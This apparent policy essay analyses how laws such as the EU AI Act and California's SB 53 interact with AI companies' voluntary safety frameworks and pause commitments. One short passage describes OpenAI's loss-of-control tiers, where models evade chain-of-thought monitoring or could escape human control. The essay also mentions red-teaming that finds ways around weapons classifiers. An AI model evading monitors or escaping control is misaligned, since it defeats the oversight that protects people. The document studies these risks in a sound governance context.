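The EU duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information and access to models, require safeguards and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the fines apply to intentional or negligent violations. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

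The effect of these powers will depend on whether the office uses them. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it can use formal powers when discussions are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in its first months will affect whether companies treat the code as a serious compliance framework or "a voluntary gesture".

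### Which companies supported these rules?

According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53. Companies were more divided over it than over SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company argued that the bill would write into law what leading developers already did and stop rivals from cutting back on safety and disclosure to compete.

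OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August 2025 it urged Newsom to treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Its main concern was having to meet different requirements in different places. It later asked California to strengthen the law.

Both companies said they supported New York's law when the governor signed it, and called for federal legislation. They also backed the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the votes as 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Their support for SB 53's basic design is unsurprising, since both had published frameworks before any law required one and could still decide what to put in them. Their support for Illinois's audits is more notable, because an auditor will see material the companies do not publish.

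*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories to the EU code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, cited "legal uncertainties" and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still show by other means that it complies with the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains. It also gives up the greater legal certainty that the Commission offers signatories.

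Mistral is perhaps the most interesting signatory, because it never published the framework it promised in Seoul. If it offers a model in the EU that belongs to the most advanced class, the code commits it to writing a framework and giving the AI Office an unredacted copy.

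## Why might legal liability make a promise weaker?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own safety policies could make those policies easier to trust, but it could also lead companies to promise less. Both predictions rest on older work in economics and law, most of it about pollution and workplace safety.

### How a penalty could strengthen a promise

Any company can promise to hold back a dangerous model, so the promise alone does not show which companies mean it. If breaking the promise would harm the company, one that does not intend to keep it has a reason not to make it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in 2023. It describes a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender would suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it failed to follow through. A public commitment "ties the hands" of the company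 that makes it, because the company loses little by making the commitment but would be harmed by abandoning it, and a fine adds to that harm.

A legal penalty may have to be large to make a promise more credible. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, ran experiments on signals of the kind states send one another. A penalty for backing down made a promise more credible when the penalty was high, but not when it was low. At low cost, the only signals that worked were those where the sender paid up front and could recover the money later. AI companies differ from states, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a small fine makes a promise much more believable.

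Legal force can also help managers who want to keep a promise. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, notes that companies struggle to get workers to wear safety helmets, and do best when managers can say the government insists on it. A safety team that wants to delay a model could tell its colleagues that releasing it would be illegal.

### How a penalty could weaken a promise

Under a law like SB 53, a precise promise exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise deleting a precise promise, softening it, or moving it to a document the law does not require the company to follow. Moving it would not remove all the risk, because SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them.

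Courts have recognised this problem in ordinary negligence cases. In the Indiana Supreme Court's *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped on a puddle in a store's garden area relied at trial on Wal-Mart's own manual for dealing with spills. The trial judge told the jurors that the manual tended to show what Wal-Mart considered ordinary care. The jury found Wal-Mart liable, and the customer was due $420,000. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires. It approved of the rule that a company's policies do not set the legal standard because the rule "encourages following the best practices without necessarily establishing them as a legal norm".

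SB 53 makes a company's own policy the standard it must meet, which is what the Indiana court wanted to avoid. Even without such a statute, a promise can create some legal risk. Wal-Mart, for example, did not dispute that jurors could see its manual. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when AI companies acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they strengthen the case that those standards represent reasonable care.

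### When does a higher penalty produce silence?

In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) modelled a related choice. They define greenwash as publicising good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad news.

1. A company has two activities. Each one succeeds with probability *r*, which adds *u* to the company's value, or fails, which adds a smaller amount, *d*. Investors know these figures but not the results.
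2. The manager has a probability *θ* (theta) of learning the result of each activity before investors do.
3. The manager decides which known results to publish, aiming for the highest share price. Outsiders can verify anything published, so the manager can withhold results but cannot lie.
4. If the company publishes one success and nothing else, an activist investigates. If the manager was hiding a failure, the activist has a probability *α* (alpha) of proving it and imposing a penalty *P*, for example through a boycott. The expected penalty is therefore *αP*.
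5. Investors then value the company. They know that a missing result could mean either that the manager is hiding a failure or that the manager doesn't know.

The penalty matters only when the manager knows of one success and one failure. The manager can then publish both, publish only the success, or publish nothing. Without a penalty, the manager publishes only the success. The most that hiding the failure could gain is *u − d*, so once the expected penalty reaches that amount, greenwash never pays. But the activist punishes only half-truths, and the manager can avoid punishment either by publishing everything or by publishing nothing. Silence is the better choice when

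*r* > 1 / (2 − *θ*).

In an example with invented numbers, a success is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and the chance of success is 80%. If the manager has a 50% chance of learning each result, the cut-off is 0.67. The chance of success is above it, so the company stays silent. Investors think it quite likely that the manager knows nothing, and they value the company at 1.27, compared with 1 if it had published both the success and the failure. If the manager has a 90% chance of learning each result, the cut-off rises to 0.91, which is above the chance of success. Investors would suspect a silent company of hiding something and value it at only 0.57, so the manager publishes both results.

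A higher penalty therefore always reduces greenwash in this model, but it does not always increase disclosure. Companies with good reputations and poor information about their own performance tend to stop disclosing, while those with worse reputations and better information tend to disclose more. Even a modest penalty can silence the companies that investors expect to do best, because these companies gain little by announcing another success.

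This suggests that penalties work better when companies have to find out how they are performing. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for public policies that encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems. Managers in their model have no reason to adopt one voluntarily, because investors are more suspicious when a well-informed company stays silent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar problem in cyber insurance, where companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested encouraging disclosure through safe harbours, which protect companies from some liability when they report risks.

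The model does not apply directly to AI safety promises. It deals with facts about past performance rather than promises about future conduct, and the penalty comes from an activist rather than a court. Companies in the model can also always stay silent, while SB 53 requires large developers to publish something on each of ten subjects. The closest these developers can come to silence is vague language, which the model leaves out. If the same logic holds, a company with a good reputation for safety has the most reason to be vague, because one more precise promise adds little to its reputation and breaking it could do a lot of damage.

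### Promising in order to avoid a law

Companies may also make voluntary promises to prevent legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who want a law but must bear the cost of campaigning for it. If companies voluntarily clean up enough, a law would add too little to justify a campaign. Companies in the model therefore do more than they otherwise would, though they can stop at the point where a campaign is no longer worthwhile. The paper also examines data on toxic chemical releases and finds that companies cut them when membership of conservation groups grew, which it uses as a measure of the threat of regulation.

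On this account, an unenforceable promise can change a company's conduct because the company wants to avoid legislation. Once a law passes, that motive disappears unless legislators might plausibly pass a stricter law. A modest law could then remove the company's reason for doing more than the law requires.

*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) offers a less flattering explanation of agreements between companies and governments. Governments may use them as weak substitutes when political opposition rules out a stronger policy. Companies then face little threat of a stronger policy, so they have little reason to promise much. The White House commitments of 2023 could fit either explanation, depending on how likely Congress was to pass a law without them.

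Companies may also have other motives. Innes and Sam (2008) list several that economists have proposed for voluntary cuts in pollution, including avoiding future liability, preventing boycotts, attracting fewer inspections, and encouraging tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would welcome a law that made its own practices compulsory.

### A worked example

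Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until it has finished certain safeguards. The model is ready, but the safeguards need another 30 days, and each day of delay costs the company $10 million in lost business. If it releases the model anyway, there is a 50% chance that the state will prove a violation and fine it $1 million, the maximum for one violation under SB 53. The other numbers are invented.

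Keeping the promise costs the company $300 million in delay, while breaking it costs an expected $0.5 million in fines. The state would have to pursue 600 separate violations, each with the same chance of success, for the expected fines to equal the cost of the delay. The assumed one in two chance may also be too high, because California does not routinely inspect companies. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

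Damage to the company's reputation would have to cost it the other $299.5 million, through lost customers, staff or investment. This is possible, especially if a fine serves as official proof to the public that the company broke its word. But *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that customers cannot directly evaluate the safety of complex AI models, so they cannot adjust what they are willing to pay.

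The company's third option is to rewrite the promise before releasing the model. Suppose this costs $0.2 million in staff and lawyers' time. The company would then face no fine for breaking the old promise, and it might lose less of its reputation than if it openly broke its word. The loss would depend partly on whether anyone noticed the change. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify material changes, but readers may still struggle to tell what has changed. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines every public version of twelve developers' frameworks to find what share of the material changes a reader could identify from the company's own account.

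Changing the rules changes the costs, shown here before any damage to reputation:

| Rules | Wait 30 days | Break the promise | Rewrite it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $300 million | $0.5 million | $0.2 million |
| Standard set from outside | $300 million | $0.5 million | Not possible |
| Maximum fine of 3% of revenue | $300 million | $450 million | $0.2 million |
| Ban on weakening the promise | $300 million | $0.5 million | Not possible |
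| Outside standard and 3% fine | $300 million | $450 million | Not possible |

If a regulator writes the rule, the company cannot rewrite it and gains nothing by being vague. But the expected penalty for breaking it is still low. The economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, cited by Braithwaite, showed formally that as a standard becomes stricter, the cost of complying rises steeply while the expected penalty stays about the same, so more companies choose to risk the penalty. Beyond some point, a stricter standard can make overall performance worse. AI companies may also object to detailed rules. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for using disclosure requirements instead of "prescriptive technical mandates".

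Braithwaite proposed a compromise in which each company would write its own rules, and a regulator would approve them or send them back if they were too weak. The company's compliance director would have to tell the regulator whenever managers overruled the compliance staff, and would be criminally liable for failing to do so. SB 53 leaves out the approval step. Even with approval, Braithwaite expected companies to slip in provisions whose implications the regulator missed. He admitted he had no satisfactory answer, except that companies find ways around every system of control.

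A fine tied to revenue can make waiting cheaper than breaking the promise. In the table, the company has annual revenue of $30 billion and the maximum fine is 3% of that, the rate in the EU AI Act. The fine would be $900 million, or an expected $450 million given the 50% chance of enforcement. On these assumptions, waiting is cheaper for any company with revenue above $20 billion. But if the company can still rewrite its promise for $0.2 million, the larger fine mainly gives it a stronger reason to do so.

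A ban on weakening the promise would stop the company from rewriting it at the last minute, but the company could still break it for $0.5 million. A ban could also discourage companies from making ambitious promises, since they could never take them back. It might also stop a company from dropping a safeguard that turned out to be useless. Requiring a regulator to approve changes would reduce that problem.

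In this example, waiting is the cheapest option only when breaking the promise is expensive and the company cannot rewrite it. A large fine combined with a ban on weakening existing promises would also make waiting the cheapest option for those promises, but it would give companies even more reason to be cautious about making new ones.

### What should we observe if each theory is right?

The theories predict different changes in what companies write and do. The last row of the table adds a rival explanation, that commercial pressure changes promises regardless of the law.

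| Theory | When promises change | Which promises change | What happens to conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability strengthens promises | When a law takes effect | Promises the law covers become more precise | Companies add safeguards or delay releases |
| Liability weakens promises | Shortly before a law takes effect, or after a lawsuit | Precise promises the law covers become vague, disappear or move to another document | It may stay the same |
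| Companies promise in order to prevent a law | Promises grow under the threat of a law and stop growing once the threat passes | Those on subjects that legislators are considering | It improves under the threat, even if nobody can enforce the promises |
| Commercial pressure weakens promises | When a model nears a threshold or a rival moves ahead | Those that would delay a release, whether or not the law covers them | Companies release models sooner or with fewer safeguards |

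Timing alone will rarely show whether a company weakened a promise because of liability or competition, since the new laws arrived while models were becoming more capable and competition was intense. Promises that are precise but easy to keep, such as publishing a report within 30 days, are more useful evidence. A company worried about lawsuits has a reason to soften even these, while a company worried about rivals can leave them alone. It would also help to compare promises that the law covers with similar ones that it doesn't, ideally from the same company.

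If penalties make promises more credible, companies can be expected to drop the ones they never meant to keep, and outsiders could trust the rest more. A shorter list of promises therefore does not by itself show that liability did harm. To tell whether a company had retreated, outsiders would also have to know whether it stopped doing what it had promised.

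## Why did some companies write a separate document for regulators?

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, but each company decides which document serves as that framework. A company that already had a voluntary framework could adopt it as its legal one, rewrite it with the law in mind, or leave it unchanged and write a separate compliance framework to meet the legal duty. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents. Google appears to use one document as both its voluntary and its legal framework.

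### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices that the bill would formalise. On 19 December, less than two weeks before the act took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major AI company had yet explained in detail how it would comply.

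Anthropic said it wrote a separate document because its voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition grew. The act protects the practice of publishing a framework, but it gives much less protection to the particular promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had just said was not its legal framework. Two months later, Anthropic removed its pause commitment from that policy, though it did so openly and explained why.

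Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the revision that removed it, describes the policy as a "voluntary framework" in its opening lines. In a footnote to version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition of the term in "separate compliance frameworks".

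The two kinds of document still overlap. Anthropic writes that its voluntary policy "may serve some regulatory requirements". Under version 3.0 of that policy, the company also began publishing Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the information in these reports looks broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU code require companies to send to regulators.

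### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI took five months longer. SB 53 required it to have a published framework from 1 January 2026. Its Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate, but OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly in those months which document it was relying on.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to have been its legal framework in February 2026. The best evidence is OpenAI's response that month, when the Midas Project accused it of breaking the framework and therefore California's new law, SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework and was confident that it had complied with the law. In the reported response, OpenAI did not argue that the group had picked the wrong document, but it would have wanted to defend its record in either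 case.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several AI laws. OpenAI names it as its framework under California's act, which removes doubt about which document has filled that role since publication. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is also the public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI maintains under the EU code. The Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

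The new document came three months after the Midas Project's accusation and nine weeks before the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers. That timing fits a company worried about being held to the Preparedness Framework, but it also fits one that simply needed something to publish for the EU.

If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework until May, its promises were enforceable for five months and may then have stopped being enforceable, even though OpenAI hadn't changed their wording. No court has decided whether replacing one framework with another counts as a material change that the company must justify under SB 53. California could also argue that parts of the older document still apply, because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details on how it decides on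 releases.

### Google and the other developers

Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The framework cites Anthropic's December announcement in a footnote, so Google knew that a separate document was possible. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI researcher, concludes that Google does not appear to have written one.

The revision strengthened some of Google's promises. Google had built its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Google added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, so that it starts assessing and reducing some risks earlier. It also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. The new standard includes background checks for staff with sensitive access, teams that look for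 insider threats, and tests that simulate well-funded attackers.

It is less clear which document Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon would rely on in California. All four had a framework before SB 53 took effect. In December 2025, METR listed Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. Microsoft's has the same name as the document OpenAI published in May, but it is the one Microsoft wrote after signing the Seoul commitments.

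The GovAI post names only Anthropic and OpenAI as having separate compliance frameworks. *Silent Revision* counts five versions of xAI's framework and two each of Meta's and Microsoft's, which suggests that these companies revised their existing frameworks. It does not list Amazon among the companies with more than one version. These findings do not establish which text each company treats as its legal framework. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, although SB 53 required a published justification for any that was material and came after 1 January 2026.

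### How do the voluntary and legal texts compare?

| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Google's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Voluntary | Legal | Apparently both |
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
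| If the risk is too high | Keep at least the ASL-3 safeguards for chemical and biological risks; explain any decision to proceed | No release until more safeguards reduce the risk enough | No release until the risk is acceptable, judged partly by what rival models offer |
| Outside review | Yearly check of procedures; review of Risk Reports in some cases | "May" seek expert input | Involves outsiders "as needed" |
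| Examples of "will" | Maintain or improve existing safeguards | Reassess the framework every year; publish material changes within 30 days | Assess the risk when a model nears a critical level |

#### Risks covered

The legal texts cover a wider range of risks than the voluntary policies. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect these to cause a catastrophe. The compliance framework covers all of them, and in December 2025 Anthropic described it as also covering sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026 Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to the description, which then included all four of the EU code's compulsory risks, shortly before the AI Office could enforce the code.

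In Anthropic's summaries, only the voluntary policy has a threshold for automated research, meaning AI that could replace or dramatically speed up top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. The law seems to have widened the list of risks, but the compulsory list doesn't include this one.

OpenAI's legal text also restores manipulation as a category. Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* cites critics who say the company dropped it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new section on manipulation has little detail. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets no tiers, and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The EU code requires measurable tiers, but OpenAI's public document is only a summary, so the full version may contain more.

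OpenAI wrote three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when people or software monitor its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts at most complex projects and can hide so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI warns that these tiers may also change substantially, except those about AI improving itself.

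Other companies had begun widening their frameworks earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most voluntary frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but that several developers added sections on manipulation and misalignment in 2025. The EU finished its code that year, so the code may have influenced them.

#### What happens when the risk is too high

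OpenAI's legal text sets a clear rule that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, the model "is not deployed unless" further safeguards reduce it sufficiently. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it uses "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. To enforce this rule, California would have to show that OpenAI had released a model it had itself judged too risky, or that it had skipped the assessment.

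The rule also applies only to deployment. On halting development, the enforceable Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to less than the voluntary Preparedness Framework did, since METR had found conditions for halting development in the latter. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that it "may" approve further development when the risk is acceptable, but does not state that it will stop when the risk is unacceptable.

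In its voluntary policy, Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting them alone. If the company proceeds despite a serious risk, it explains in the Risk Report why it thinks the benefits justify doing so.

Google can release a model that has reached a critical level for misuse if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. One factor is whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available, since Google's release would then add little risk. For security, Google can use its recommended standard or "otherwise assess" that its protection is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies use. Both provisions are competitor clauses, which let a company relax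 its safeguards if rivals do not match them. In a legally enforceable document, they also make a violation much harder to prove.

#### Outside review

The commitments to outside review are strongest in the voluntary text. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, an outside party checks each year whether the company followed its main procedures. Anthropic must also have an outsider review a Risk Report, but only if the report concerns a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. Williams and Freund call these conditions narrow. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review in other cases and to approve the choice of reviewer.

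OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". Google involves outside experts "as needed", and the GovAI post criticises Google for not explaining when that would be, what the experts would do or what information they would receive. SB 53 probably permits this vagueness, because it requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors but does not require it to use any.

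#### "Will" and "may"

In its legal text, OpenAI often writes "will" about things the law already requires. For example, it says it will reassess the framework at least once every 12 months and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days, both of which California requires. Anthropic's compliance framework has a similar promise about changes, and *Silent Revision* finds that it follows the statute almost word for word. Such promises add little because the law requires the same actions without them.

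Much of OpenAI's document is in the present tense, as in "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations". *Silent Revision* counts such statements as the strongest kind of commitment, on the grounds that a policy describes what a company has undertaken to keep doing. A defence lawyer could argue that they only describe what the company was doing when it wrote them. That reading has some support, because OpenAI introduces the document as a record of its "current" processes.

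Voluntary policies are not always firmer than the documents companies write for regulators. Anthropic's policy includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic plans to publicly grade its own progress towards them.

### Did frameworks become fuller as deadlines approached?

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, in which seven experts graded nine companies, offers some evidence that five developers expanded their safety frameworks. These were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For example, Meta gave more detail on how it identifies risks, and Google extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company.

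Longer documents did not earn high marks. Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Meta's overall grade rose from the previous winter, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same. Overall grades also reflect matters unrelated to the frameworks, including military work and current harms, so we cannot conclude from them that the new documents failed.

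The institute's criticisms are more useful. It could not tell which body inside Google can halt a release without senior executives' agreement. It urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews risks. It found no procedure at xAI for deciding about a release after a threshold is breached. These criticisms all concern who must act when a test goes badly. A company can leave that vague while adding many pages about how it tests.

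*Silent Revision* also gives reason to doubt that a fuller framework is a stronger one. It traces 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and finds that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. An AI system did the first round of classification, and the paper's author individually reviewed about a third of the results. The finding shows that a framework can gain new sections while its older commitments are weakened or removed, but it does not measure the effect of SB 53, because some of the revisions predate the law.

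### Should companies keep the documents separate?

Companies have a legitimate reason to write separate documents, because their own definitions of catastrophic risk can differ from the law's. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion of damage could be a catastrophe under SB 53 without threatening the stability of global systems, which Anthropic usually focuses on. OpenAI similarly says that its Preparedness Framework can use its own definition of catastrophic risk and does not depend on a legal threshold for computing power. A voluntary framework could therefore cover a dangerous model that was trained with too little computing power for the law to apply.

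Having a separate document for regulators also makes it easier for companies to promise more than the law requires. Anthropic, for example, plans to collect records of all critical AI development in the company and have AI search them for security threats and misconduct, including by the AI systems themselves. If this goal were in its legal framework, Anthropic could be penalized for falling short. The Indiana Supreme Court worried about this kind of deterrent in the Wal-Mart case.

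Writing a separate document for regulators may leave the stronger promises unenforced. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, but would have a harder case if OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The same problem will affect Illinois's audits from 2028. However, a company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could still break SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

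The GovAI researcher who reviewed Google's framework does not think separate documents were necessary and "tentatively" welcomes Google's decision to keep one. The definitions do not seem to require separate documents, since a single text can define a term in two ways or state which parts apply to which models. METR (2025) had already published a free sample framework that draws mainly on the EU code and partly on companies' voluntary policies.

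If Anthropic and OpenAI had to merge their documents, however, they might lower their voluntary promises to the level of their legal ones. Google's single document has the broad exceptions and loose language on outside review that a company might want in a text that regulators can enforce. But Google also strengthened its security promises, so legal exposure did not stop it from promising more.

Keeping a separate document for regulators has also made changes to Anthropic's enforceable text harder to check than changes to its voluntary one. The company has published a marked-up copy of every change to the Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Its compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and *Silent Revision* found that Anthropic had removed the first three from the framework's host website. The current version lists the changes, but the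 public can no longer compare the texts to see whether the list is complete.

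## What happened to the promises to stop?

A promise to pause may be the most expensive promise an AI company can make, because keeping it could mean holding back a finished model while rivals release theirs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each made a version of it before any law required them to. By April 2025 all three had added terms about what they might do if competitors were less careful, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause.

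Two companies did hold back work later that year. In August OpenAI stopped some of its work on a model called Astra, which it suspected had reached the highest risk level in its safety framework. In November Anthropic delayed its next advanced models, although it no longer had a general promise to stop.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic promised in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next safety level. The policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions after consulting governments, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

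Anthropic kept the basic promise through the 2.x versions of its policy, from October 2024 to May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But the company gave itself more ways to comply. If the full safeguards weren't ready, it could use simpler interim measures that provided the same level of assurance. It would withdraw a model or pause training only if those measures were also inadequate.

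The second series also contained a competitor clause. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under version 1.0, loosening the rules would have taken something like a rogue state rather than an ordinary competitor.

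The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records smaller retreats in the same period:

- Version 2.0 doubled the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also stopped treating a model's ability to replicate itself as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards.
- Version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
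- Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

These versions also added some duties, including a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave reasons for most of the changes. For example, it wrote that testing every three months had made its teams test often instead of thoroughly. When it published version 2.0, it disclosed that it had once missed the three-month deadline by three days.

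Anthropic went much further in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out the safeguards that the company believes the whole industry would need, but states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Two narrower promises to delay remain, but they apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

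- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

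Neither promise applies if Anthropic has close rivals and one of them is careless. A pause would probably have the greatest downside in that situation, which is also the one Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. The company warns that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition has been met.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | What rivals' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
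| 1.0 (2023) | Whenever safeguards fell behind its models' abilities | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | If neither the required safeguards nor equivalent interim measures were ready | Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival was careless |
| 3.0 (2026) | For "highly capable" models, in two situations | Anthropic must delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its rivals are careful |
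| 3.4 (2026) | As in 3.0, and it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in 3.0 |

### What Anthropic kept and what it added

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, and its promise to maintain or improve them is fairly specific. For instance, the classifiers that block dangerous material must be at least as robust as the first ones it used.

Above that level, Anthropic promises much less than it recommends. If a model could help experts create weapons far worse than past pandemics, Anthropic thinks its developer should be able to withstand even well-resourced attackers. This would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic itself promises protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model.

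The main additions concern disclosure. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, normally approve these reports. As under the old competitor clause, Anthropic can still argue in a report for going ahead because of the risks that other companies' models already pose, but if its case relies heavily on those risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the report.

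Anthropic must also ask outside reviewers to comment publicly on a Risk Report within 30 days, but only in the narrow circumstances that Williams and Freund criticised. When it published version 3.0, Anthropic said none of its models required such a review yet, though it was already running trials.

By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the non-binding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap by starting ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. A third goal was to build a system that finds ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A company can work hard towards a goal that nobody can enforce, but Anthropic chose goals that it expected to reach, and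 none of these three required it to hold back a model.

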